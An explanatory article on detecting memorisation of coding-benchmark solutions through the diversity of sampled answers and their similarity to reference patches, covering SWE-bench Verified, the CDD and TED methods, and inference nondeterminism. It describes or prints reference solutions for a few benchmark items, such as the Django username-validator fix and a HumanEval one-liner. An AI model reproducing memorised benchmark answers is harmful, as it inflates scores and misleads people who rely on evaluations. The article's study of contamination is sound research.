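# Code diversity and gold-patch similarity as signals of memorisation versus reasoning in language-model code generation

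## What does it mean for a model to recall a solution instead of working it out?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to write code by training on enormous amounts of it. Much of that code comes from public sites such as GitHub, where programmers also report bugs and publish fixes. Researchers use the same sites to build tests of how well models can program. A model that passes such a test may have worked out the fix or reproduced one from its training data, and a correct answer looks the same in both cases. The difference matters when people use the score to predict how well the model will do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

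Two easily measured signals might distinguish recalled solutions from ones the model worked out. Code diversity is how much a model's solutions differ when it gets the same problem several times. Gold similarity is how closely a solution matches the one human programmers wrote. Code diversity requires only the model's output, and gold similarity also requires the human solution, so outsiders can compute both even for a commercial model whose training data is secret.

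### One problem from a coding benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the code change that resolved it. Some of the problems turned out to be vague or to have unfair tests. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the SWE-bench problems, and released 500 of those that passed as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It was for some time the standard benchmark for coding models, though OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

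One of the 500 problems, django__django-11099, concerns Django, a framework for building websites. It starts from an issue text, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, in which Grosse reported that Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. Django checks usernames against a regular expression, a pattern that describes which strings are allowed. The pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which `^` marks the start of the name and `$` the end, but in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break. Grosse suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead, which uses `\A` and `\Z` to mark the start and end.

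The model receives the issue text and the repository (all the project's code) as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the gold patch, the human-written change that the project adopted and the benchmark keeps as its reference solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the gold patch for this problem. The patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places and leaves `^` unchanged.

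The model also doesn't see the tests that decide its score. Some of these fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, while others already pass and must continue to pass. Debian's recent copy of the relevant Django test file, *test_validators.py*, contains two usernames with a trailing line break, one for each validator to reject.

Scoring does not use the gold patch. A model that follows Grosse and writes `\A` should pass just as one that keeps `^` does, because the two markers behave identically here. According to the ticket, a Django contributor checked this and then went back to `^`. The gold patch thus differs from the suggested fix in a detail that does not affect what the code does. Such details are useful for detecting memorisation because the task gives no reason to prefer one version. This one is weak evidence, though, because a programmer who changes only the faulty character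 will arrive at the gold patch without having seen it.

Many of the benchmark's problems are about this small. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer could fix 39% of the problems in under 15 minutes, and the gold patches for these change five lines on average (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. For the Claude models, Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities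 become about 94% and 6%, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the likelier token. Repeated sampling means giving the model the same problem several times, each in a fresh conversation, and collecting the answers.

Answers to the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0, where one would expect them to be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way companies' servers process many users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order affects how the results are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Outsiders also cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that requests that set it can return an error on Claude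 Haiku 5.5, a model launched in October.

A model that has memorised a solution would be nearly certain of each next token. Modest differences in that certainty greatly change how often the model reproduces the complete solution exactly. In a hypothetical case where the memorised patch is 60 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the whole patch in about 55% of runs at temperature 1. If the probability is 90% per token, the figure drops to about 0.2%.

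### Four claims that are easy to run together

When someone says that a model "has seen the benchmark", they may mean any of four things:

1. Exposure (also called contamination): the problem, its solution or a variant of either was in the training data.
2. Memorisation: the model has stored a particular solution, so that a suitable prompt can bring it out.
3. Recall: in this run, the model's answer came from a stored solution.
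4. Dependence: the model would have failed this problem without recalling the solution.

Recall presupposes memorisation, and memorisation presupposes exposure. None of the inferences runs safely in the other direction.

Half the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and Brand and Denain think it safe to assume that current models have trained on the projects, their later changes and the issues themselves. But a model does not memorise everything it trains on. OpenAI compares this kind of exposure to showing students the questions and answers before an exam, which will raise their scores even if they do not memorise the answers. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026), a study of small models, describes models that had trained on test problems without their outputs settling on any fixed answer. A detector that looks for such settling could not identify them.

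Inferring recall from memorisation is just as unsafe. OpenAI got Gemini 3 Flash to print the gold patch for the username problem from a prompt that gave no information about the task except its identifier, which shows that the model had memorised the patch. But in an ordinary benchmark run, the prompt contains Grosse's explanation and the faulty code, and a model might use those to work out the repair. Even if it did recall the patch, it is doubtful that its success depended on recall. The issue text gives the cause of the bug and a working pattern, so a capable model would very probably have passed without recalling the patch.

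A matching output does not by itself establish memorisation. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that counts from 1 to 1,000. Its output may match some training text, but it could produce the sequence without having trained on that text. They also imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker relies less on memory because they can predict many of the words from knowing the language. On this view, memorisation comes in degrees. Their measure compares how well a model predicts a text after training on it with the best it manages when that text is left out of training, and counts only the improvement as memorisation.

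Measuring dependence requires the same kind of comparison, applied to solving a problem instead of predicting a text. We would need to know how the model would have done if it had never seen the fix. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model without the fix, which outsiders can't do for a large commercial model and which would be very expensive for the developer. But readers of benchmark scores usually care about dependence, because a remembered fix inflates the score only where the model would otherwise have failed.

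A single answer can also mix recall and problem-solving. In another Django problem, django__django-14725, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, in the reasoning it wrote out before answering, mentioned this parameter and placed its introduction around Django version 4.1 or 4.2. This resembles the information in Django's release notes. Release notes describe a change without giving its code, so the model still had to work out the implementation or recall it from a further memory that did not appear in its reasoning. Both labels may apply to such an answer, so it is more useful to ask which parts were recalled and which were worked out than to classify the whole answer as one or the other.

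### Why repetition and resemblance might reveal recall

Using code diversity to detect memorisation assumes that a model stores a single solution to a problem that usually has several. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) assumes that a model will repeat a memorised solution in every separate session, whereas a model that reasons will vary its solutions, even at temperature 0. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) based an earlier detection method on a similar idea, proposing that a model's sampled outputs cluster closely around its temperature-0 output when it has trained on the test problem. Neither method requires knowing the stored solution.

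The argument for gold similarity is different. Jimenez and colleagues point out that models are free to write solutions that differ from the reference, since only the tests count. If a model still uses the same helper function, variable names and order of conditions as the original programmer, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Song goes further and treats a verbatim gold patch as direct evidence of memorisation. That is reasonable for a long patch full of arbitrary choices, but much less so for the username fix, where the obvious repair and the gold patch are the same.

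Code diversity and gold-patch similarity can each be high or low, and each of the four combinations can be explained with or without recall.

| | High gold similarity | Low gold similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low code diversity** | The model recalls the gold patch every time. Or the problem leaves only one sensible fix (convergence). Or the issue text states the fix (solution leakage). | The model recalls a stored solution other than the gold patch. Or it follows a suggestion in the issue that the project later altered. Or it makes the same mistake every time. |
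| **High code diversity** | The model recalls the gold patch in some runs and not in others. Or it solves the problem afresh each time, and the gold patch is the most popular of several routes. | The model works out a variety of valid fixes. Or it guesses, and fails in various ways. Or it recalls an idea or a name and writes new code around it. |

The username problem could fall in more than one of these cells without any recall. A model that always makes the smallest possible repair will produce the gold patch in every run. If it instead always copies Grosse's suggestion, its patches will be just as repetitive but will differ from the gold patch by one marker in each of the two patterns. In a two-line change, that difference would be noticeable on some measures.

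A model that repeatedly produces the same solution may be recalling it even if it doesn't match the gold patch. The public record of a bug often holds several solutions, including abandoned proposals and later rewrites, and the model may have stored any of them. Song interprets one problem as a case of this kind. Gold similarity alone would miss such a case, and code diversity alone could not distinguish it from an error the model keeps repeating.

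If diversity and gold similarity use the same measure, a model's answers cannot all be close to the gold patch and also differ widely from one another. Take edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. If every answer is within three edits of the gold patch, no two answers can be more than six edits apart. When both signals are high, either the average combines close matches with distant ones, or the signals measure different things, such as the wording of the code for diversity and its behaviour for gold similarity.

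### How much a signal should count

Since every combination has rival explanations, the useful question about a signal is how much more often it appears when the model recalls than when it solves the problem. Probability theory gives this an exact form, known as the likelihood ratio:

odds of recall after seeing the signal = odds of recall before × (probability of the signal under recall ÷ probability of the signal under problem-solving)

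A signal is evidence of recall only to the extent that it is more common when a model recalls a solution than when it works one out. Even a striking signal is not evidence either way if it is equally common in both cases.

How strongly a match with the gold patch suggests recall depends on the problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose models exposed to a fix always answer from memory, while unexposed models have to work it out. If the fix is long, exposed models might match the gold patch only 50% of the time, because memory is imperfect or sometimes brings up another version. If unexposed models match it 5% of the time, a match multiplies the odds of recall by 10. For a one-line fix, exposed models might match 90% of the time and unexposed models 60%. Recall then produces a match more often than it did for the long fix, but a match multiplies the odds of recall by only 1.5. If the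 initial probability of recall is 20%, a match raises it to about 71% for the long fix and about 27% for the short one.

A failure to match is evidence against recall, and unlike a match, it is more informative for the one-line fix than for the long one. For the long fix, a model would fail to match 50% of the time if it recalled the solution and 95% if it didn't, so a failure cuts the odds of recall roughly in half. For the one-line fix, the figures are 10% and 40%, so a failure cuts the odds to a quarter, because a model that remembered such a simple change would seldom get it wrong.

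The simplifying assumption matters in this example because real exposed models recall on some problems and reason on others. So comparing exposed with unexposed models strictly measures evidence of exposure. It shows how likely a match is without recall, since an unexposed model has nothing to recall, but it does not isolate the runs in which an exposed model used its memory.

If a model matches the gold patch on the one-line fix in all five runs, the later matches add little evidence to the first, because whatever makes the obvious repair likely in one run makes it likely in the others. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each match, which gives about 7.6, would therefore overstate the evidence. Low code diversity may also add little to high gold similarity, because a problem with only one sensible fix will produce both.

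## How is the diversity of repeated answers measured and turned into a test for memorisation?

To use code diversity as a test for memorisation, researchers must choose how to measure the difference between two programs and how to combine the differences among many answers into one score. Either choice can change which problems look memorised.

### Text, syntax and behaviour

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. One of them asks for a function that looks at the first `k` numbers in a list and adds up those with at most two digits. The benchmark's reference solution takes one line:

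```python
return sum(elem for elem in arr[:k] if len(str(elem)) <= 2)
```

*Generalization or Memorization* prints another correct solution, which uses a loop:

```python
sum = 0
for i in range(k):
    if len(str(arr[i])) <= 2:
        sum += arr[i]
return sum
```

The two functions differ greatly as text. Turning one into the other takes 22 edits to Python tokens, ignoring line breaks and indentation, even though the one-line version has only 23 tokens. Their syntax trees, the nested structures that Python builds when it parses a program, also differ. But the two functions behave identically, and both return 24 on the example in the problem statement.

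Small changes to the one-line solution make the levels disagree in other ways:

| Compared with the one-line solution | Text | Syntax tree | Result on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop | 22 edits | Different | Same (24) |
| The same line with `elem` renamed `x` | 3 edits | Identical if names are ignored | Same (24) |
| The same line with `<` in place of `<=` | 1 edit | One node differs | Different (3) |

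Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured diversity in text, syntax and behaviour. For text, they counted distinct runs of four tokens. For syntax, they replaced every name with a standard one, cut each program's syntax tree into pieces of a fixed height, and divided the number of distinct pieces in two programs by the total number. Two identical programs score at most one half, because every piece appears in both. For behaviour, they ran the programs on the same test inputs and treated two programs as equivalent only if every output matched. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) instead measures the share of inputs on which two programs give different outputs.

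Measuring diversity by how programs behave, rather than by their text or syntax, can reverse a conclusion. Shypula and colleagues compared models that had only learned from example answers with models that had also gone through preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The preference-tuned models wrote code with less varied text and syntax, but they produced more programs that both ran and behaved differently from one another, mainly because more of their programs ran.

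Diversity in behaviour is the least useful kind for detecting memorisation on a benchmark, because every passing solution gives the required output on every test. Shypula and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models open-ended tasks that described the input but did not specify what to compute.

Programs can also reach the same output by different steps, as two sorting algorithms do. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) compares programs by their intermediate results. In one of its test cases, similarity was 1.00 when measured on final outputs and 0.56 when measured on intermediate results. Comparing intermediate results could in principle distinguish passing solutions that use different methods.

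The best measures for detecting recall probably lie between raw text and behaviour, because a model can reproduce a stored solution with a few names changed. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) uses JPlag, a plagiarism detector, and defines diversity as one minus the average JPlag similarity between pairs of answers. Renaming variables or changing the layout affects JPlag much less than n-gram overlap, which counts the short runs of tokens that two programs share.

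Even measures that all aim to capture similarity can rank models differently. Chon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?*, applied three to the same answers: a tool that detects copied code, a comparison of embeddings (lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent programs), and similarity ratings by GPT-4. They report these results for two models on introductory problems at temperature 0.8, where a higher number means more repetitive answers:

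| Model | Copy detector | Embeddings | GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6 | 89.1 | 43.2 |
| CodeLlama 13B, instruction-tuned | 38.8 | 84.6 | 59.8 |

GPT-3.5 is the more repetitive model when measured by embeddings, but clearly the less repetitive one when judged by GPT-4. At a temperature of 0.2, GPT-3.5's three scores rise to 65.2, 94.4 and 76.8. A diversity score therefore means little unless the measure and temperature are known.

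### From many answers to one score

The most common way to combine the differences is to average over all pairs of answers:

diversity = sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Comparing 50 answers with one another means checking 1,225 pairs. The alternative is to compare each answer only with one output chosen as a reference, which takes 50 comparisons.

Comparing answers in pairs and comparing each one with a reference give different results when a model recalls a solution only occasionally. Suppose 10 of 50 answers are copies of one stored solution and the other 40 are all different. Only 45 of the 1,225 pairs match, which is less than 4%. If the reference is the stored solution, 20% of the answers match it, so the repetition is much easier to see. If the reference is anything else, none of the copies match it and the score does not detect them.

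*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) uses all the pairs to estimate how many different algorithms a set of solutions contains. Its measure, the Vendi score, is 1 when all the solutions are identical and equals the number of solutions when none resemble each other. The study collected 50 solutions from each of 24 models to each of 1,000 programming-contest problems. The most diverse model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84. Human solutions scored 14.27, even though the typical problem had only about 25 of them. Fifty answers from a current model normally contain only a handful of approaches, so a test for memorisation has to require more repetition than that.

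### A test that needs only the model's output

The best-known test of this kind is Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD), which *Generalization or Memorization* introduced in 2024. It measures text and compares every answer with a single reference. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. Generate one output at temperature 0, to use as the reference.
2. Generate 50 samples at temperature 0.8.
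3. Count the edit distance in tokens between each sample and the reference.
4. Set the limit for a near match at 5% of the length of the longest sample, treating any length above 100 tokens as 100. The limit is therefore never more than 5 edits.
5. Divide the number of near matches by the number of samples. This is the peakedness.
6. Flag the problem as contaminated if the peakedness is above 0.01.

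As a formula:

peakedness = (number of samples whose edit distance from the reference is at most α × l) ÷ n

Here α is 0.05, l is the capped length and n is 50.

Suppose that the longest sample has 120 tokens, so l is 100 and the limit is 5 edits. If 49 samples are more than 30 edits from the reference and one is 4 edits away, the peakedness is 1/50, or 0.02. This is above the default threshold of 0.01, so CDD flags the problem. With 50 samples, the peakedness can only be 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, so the default threshold flags a problem if even one sample nearly matches the reference, however different the other 49 are.

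The limit also depends on the length of the longest sample. If every answer to the HumanEval problem above were about as long as the one-line solution, 5% of the length would be barely more than one token, so only one edit would be allowed. A copy with `elem` renamed `x` is 3 edits away, so it would not count as a near match. But if one of the 50 samples were 100 tokens long, the limit would rise to 5 edits for all of them, and the renamed copy would count.

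*No Memorization, No Detection* cuts all outputs to their first 100 tokens before comparing them. This makes little difference on HumanEval, where the reference solutions average 69 tokens, but the comparison would leave out the rest of a long patch.

CDD also needs control of the temperature, which some companies no longer give to users.

### Why CDD leaves out the reference solution

*Generalization or Memorization* first describes a simpler version of CDD that compares each sample with the benchmark's reference solution. This gold-similarity test would work only if the model had trained on the solution in its original form. Training data may instead contain a translation of the problem, a copy with added explanations or a different correct solution. CDD therefore compares the samples with the model's own temperature-0 output, which stands in for whatever the model has memorised, so it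 tests diversity instead of gold similarity.

*Generalization or Memorization* illustrates the point with the problem about two-digit numbers. It trained one copy of CodeLlama on the loop version of the solution and shows ten of that model's outputs, five of which are exact copies of the loop. The loop is 22 edits from the one-line reference solution, so comparing the outputs with the reference would have missed all five copies.

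The paper trained another copy of the model on the one-line solution itself. None of the ten outputs it prints from this copy matches the solution exactly, but eight are the same line with a different variable name, some with an extra pair of brackets or a comment. The original model wrote longer and much more varied answers, and most were wrong.

Because of this substitution, CDD cannot tell a recalled solution from an obvious one that the model works out every time. *Generalization or Memorization* argues that close agreement between samples is very unlikely without memorisation, and the method depends on this claim.

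### How well CDD detected planted leaks

To find out how often a detector is right, researchers need models whose exposure to the test problems is known. *Generalization or Memorization* created them by fine-tuning (further training) CodeLlama and CodeGen, each with about 7 billion parameters, on HumanEval problems. The versions differed in how much other code was mixed in, the learning rate, whether the solutions were originals or variants, and how many times the model went through the leaked problems, up to 20. The models before fine-tuning served as the clean cases, assuming they had not already trained on HumanEval.

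Each detector then predicted whether a given model had trained on a given problem. In the results for code, accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and F1 combines the share of contaminated cases that the detector flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random contaminated case a higher score than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

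| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDD | 0.715 | 0.694 | 0.761 |
| Min-k% Prob | 0.563 | 0.524 | 0.565 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.524 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| Perplexity | 0.513 | 0.593 | 0.491 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the reference solution is according to the model, and Min-k% Prob uses only the solution's least likely tokens. Both require the model's token probabilities, which many companies do not provide, and both did little better than guessing here. CDD was clearly better, though it was wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

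If half the cases were contaminated, the accuracy of 0.715 and F1 of 0.694 would mean that CDD flagged about 65% of contaminated cases and 22% of clean ones. A flag would then multiply the odds of exposure by about 3, which is useful evidence but far from proof. This estimate applies only to the kind of exposure in this experiment, repeated fine-tuning on a small set of leaked problems, which is much stronger than having a solution somewhere in a huge body of training text. Even after repeated exposure, *No Memorization, No Detection* found in 2026, CDD often fails on small models.

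*Generalization or Memorization* also applied CDD to two versions of ChatGPT from 2023, whose training data is secret. It used much stricter settings, counting only exact matches and flagging a problem only if more than 20% of the samples matched.

| Problems | Flagged, earlier version | Flagged, later version | Solved, earlier and later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 24% | 41% | 61% and 72% |
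| HumanEval, rewritten | 10% | 11% | 43% and 47% |
| New contest problems | 0% | 0% | 6% and 8% |

CDD flagged none of the new contest problems, as expected if it works, because they came out after ChatGPT's training data ended. But ChatGPT could hardly solve these problems, and a model may vary its answers simply because it is struggling. The HumanEval problems rewritten with new function signatures and instructions in German, French or Chinese make a fairer comparison, because ChatGPT still solved over 40% of them. The number of flags fell by more than half after the rewriting. This fits memorisation of the original wording, although the rewriting also made the problems harder.

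### Correcting the score

*Generalization or Memorization* proposes a companion method to CDD, Trustworthy Evaluation via output Distribution (TED), to measure how well a model does without recalled answers, assuming CDD can identify them. TED discards every sample within two edits of the temperature-0 output, removes exact duplicates from the rest, and calculates the pass rate on what remains.

In one experiment, a model's pass rate on leaked problems rose from 21.9% to 93.0% after 20 epochs of extra training on them. TED lowered the 93.0% to 30.8%. Most of that drop came from discarding samples close to the temperature-0 output, since removing duplicates alone lowered the pass rate only to 83.1%. For the model without the extra training, TED lowered the pass rate only slightly, from 21.9% to 20.9%.

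However, TED does not fully restore the original score. After seven passes through the leaked problems, the model's pass rate was 55.3%, and TED lowered it to 36.4%, still well above the original 21.9%. Some of the remaining gain may come from recalled solutions that differ from the temperature-0 output by more than two edits. Some may also be real improvement from training on programming problems.

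TED can also remove too much. It discards answers that resemble the model's most likely answer, whether or not the model recalled them. The clean model lost little because its answers varied widely. A stronger model that reliably finds the same short, correct solution would lose most of its correct answers, and if all 50 samples were within two edits of the temperature-0 output, TED would leave nothing to score. A TED score is therefore a risky estimate of what the model would have achieved without exposure.

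### What happened when CDD was applied to hardware code

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *VeriContaminated*, used CDD on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They took 50 samples per problem from 12 models on two benchmarks, RTLLM and VerilogEval, with α at 0.05. As a second detector they used Min-K% Prob. Some of their results were:

| Model | Flagged by CDD (RTLLM / VerilogEval) | Flagged by Min-K% Prob (RTLLM / VerilogEval) | Pass rate (RTLLM / VerilogEval) |
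|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| LLaMA 2 | 24% / 18% | 84% / 68% | 0% / 4% |
| CodeQwen 1.5 | 78% / 26% | 10% / 4% | 26% / 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% / 99% | 100% / 97% | 32% / 37% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 100% | 98% / 99% | 44% / 60% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are almost completely contaminated and that this explains why they write better Verilog than the other models, but the data does not establish this. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these problems the models trained on, so outsiders cannot check how many of CDD's flags are correct. The pass rates also fit poorly with the models recalling correct solutions. CDD flagged GPT-4o on every problem in RTLLM, but GPT-4o passed only 44% of them. On the rest, it must have been repeating something other than a working solution, perhaps its own mistake.

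At least some of the flags have a simpler explanation. More capable models may give both more consistent and more accurate answers, and CDD needs only one near match in 50 answers to flag a problem. A test that flags every problem also cannot show which ones a model recalled, even if the model trained on all of them.

The two detectors, CDD and Min-K% Prob, give similar results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but very different results for other models. For LLaMA 2 on RTLLM, CDD flags 24% of problems and Min-K% Prob flags 84%. For CodeQwen 1.5, CDD flags 78% and Min-K% Prob flags 10%. If both detectors are meant to measure exposure, at least one must be badly wrong about each of these two models.

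The results also depend heavily on the settings. When Wang and colleagues raised α above 0.9, CDD flagged more than 90% of problems on both benchmarks. This is expected, because almost any answer counts as a near match when the limit is 90% of the length. They also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 with α at 0, which counts only exact matches. CDD flagged about 20% of problems for the 8-billion-parameter model and nearly 100% for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models. They attribute the difference to larger models covering more training data, but it could equally arise because larger models answer more consistently.

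Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two collections of Verilog code and applied a version of TED that discards a chosen percentage of samples. The pass rate fell as they discarded more. They attribute the fall to the removal of memorised answers, but discarding a model's most typical answers would also lower its score if it had reached them by reasoning.

### When the exposure comes from reinforcement learning

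In the original CDD experiments, models learned leaked solutions by training to predict their text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and rewards for correct answers make it more likely to repeat what it did. A benchmark problem can leak into this stage without its solution. The model may then have no fixed text to memorise, but it may learn to repeat an approach of its own that earned the reward.

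Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), including members of the group that developed CDD, tested it on this kind of exposure in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*. They added mathematics and logic problems to the reinforcement learning data of two 7-billion-parameter models and held out similar problems for comparison. CDD's average AUC was 0.51 for one model and 0.50 for the other, about the same as guessing. They did not test code, where the result might be different.

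Tao and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied even on problems it did not train on, so low diversity alone is a poor sign that a model trained on a problem. Their method asks the model for a second answer that differs from its first and compares the model's token-by-token uncertainty in the two answers. On problems from its training, the model tended to repeat much the same pattern of uncertainty even when told to change its approach. The method raised the average AUC to 0.70 and 0.64, but it requires token probabilities as well as the text of the answers.

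## What besides recall makes repeated answers agree?

CDD relies on the claim that a model rarely gives nearly identical answers unless it has memorised them. *Generalization or Memorization* supports this claim with a short calculation whose result depends heavily on one number.

### Confidence and length

Let q be the probability that two outputs have the same next token, given that they have matched so far. If q is the same at every step, the probability that they match for L tokens is:

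probability of identical outputs = q^L

*Generalization or Memorization* sets q at 0.95 and L at 100, which gives about 0.006. But a small rise in q changes the result completely:

| Length of output | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 | q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 28% | 78% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 tokens | Almost 0% | 0.7% | 61% |

With q at 0.99, two outputs as long as HumanEval's average reference solution would be identical half the time.

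A model can reach 99% without having memorised the solution, because much of a program follows from the task and from the code already written. In the one-line HumanEval solution `return sum(elem for elem in arr[:k] if len(str(elem)) <= 2)`, the names `arr` and `k` come from the problem statement. The model can choose the name `elem`, but it must then use the same name in the other two places, and it has even less choice about the closing brackets.

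The formula also gives the same result whatever makes the model certain. If q is 0.95 in both cases, a model will repeat a half-remembered solution no more often than one of the same length that it works out.

Even if 0.95 is the right value, CDD will flag clean problems more often than the calculation suggests, because one near match in 50 samples is enough. If each sample has a 0.6% chance of matching exactly, at least one of the 50 will match on about 26% of problems. If a differing token never affected later tokens, about 62% of 100-token samples would have five differences or fewer, which CDD counts as a near match. In practice one different token often changes what follows, so the share of near matches would be between 0.6% and 62%.

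The paper's data supports the assumption for the model it tested. Before CodeLlama was trained on the leaked problems, only 0.35% of comparisons between its outputs were exact matches. A single exposure to those problems raised that share more than twentyfold. Length and difficulty are unlikely to explain the increase, because the problems stayed the same. However, these results do not show how often outputs would match on clean problems for a model that makes more confident predictions to begin with.

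### Noise at temperature 0

At temperature 0, any diversity in a model's answers must come from the system that runs the model, whether the model recalls or reasons. Song's nine-problem study nevertheless used this diversity to tell recall from reasoning, so the behaviour of this noise matters.

Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the routines that do the model's arithmetic with versions whose results do not depend on how many requests the server is handling, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

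The number of distinct answers fell from 80 to 1 between the two tests, although the model's knowledge had not changed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes another system, ReproFuse, on which repeated temperature-0 runs always give the same output on the same type of chip. A test that treats identical temperature-0 answers as recall would flag every problem on such a system.

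On ordinary systems, noise has more opportunities to change a long answer than a short one. If two runs have a 0.2% chance of diverging at each token, they have a 74% chance of still being identical after 150 tokens, but only a 10% chance after 1,150. This rate is realistic, at least for prose. The counts in the Feynman test imply that between about 1% and 8% of pairs were identical after 1,000 tokens, an average rate of 0.26% to 0.44% per token. A model may therefore show low diversity on a problem with a short answer and high diversity on one with a long answer, even if it recalls neither.

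The rate varies, because a rounding error can change the choice only between tokens that are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that point. An answer with no such near ties could stay identical across runs for thousands of tokens.

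Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. When numbers were stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point, compared with only 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) compared two 16-bit formats on identical hardware and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark.

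The amount of reasoning a model writes before answering also affects whether its repeated answers agree. On easy programming problems in BF16, the average standard deviation of output length between set-ups was about 5,500 tokens for the reasoning model and about 8 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning. These lengths include the reasoning, so they do not show how much the final programs differed. But a model that reasons at length has many more chances to diverge before it starts on the code.

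Commercial services also differ in their noise. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature 0. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave ten identical texts for 76% of college mathematics questions. GPT-4o did so for none, though it chose the same option all ten times on half of them. Longer outputs agreed less. When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs did not vary. A difference in temperature-0 diversity between two commercial models may therefore reflect their servers more than what either has memorised.

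### Training that narrows the range

Developers first train a base model to predict huge amounts of text. They then post-train it, usually on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. If post-training makes answers more alike in general, two models with the same exposure to a benchmark can have very different diversity scores.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how post-training affects output diversity in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They collected 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, including the short Python problems in HumanEval and MBPP. They removed any written-out reasoning and compared the final answers by their embeddings. The version trained to reason before answering kept 38% of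 the base model's diversity on average, and the version trained to answer directly kept 34%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

Almost all of the reasoning version's loss of diversity came from the first stage of training, when it learned from example answers written by just two other models. Turning off its written-out reasoning did not restore the diversity, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They also found that a model with low diversity on one task tended to have low diversity on all of them. A single threshold for every model will therefore flag some models more often because of how their developers trained them.

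Recall of benchmark solutions cannot easily explain all of this narrowing. The versions share a base model, so they had the same exposure during its training. The post-training data shared at most 2% of its 13-token runs with MBPP, yet diversity on MBPP still fell, and 38% of the fall remained among correct solutions alone. HumanEval provides weaker evidence because it overlapped more with the post-training data. On both benchmarks, post-training might still make it easier to elicit solutions the base model had already memorised.

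Shypula and colleagues largely avoided that problem by using open-ended tasks with no reference solution to recall. Even so, models tuned with reinforcement learning scored 2.4 standard deviations lower on syntactic variety, and 1.2 lower on textual variety, than models that had only learned from example answers. Among programs that ran, preference-tuned models also produced more programs that behaved identically.

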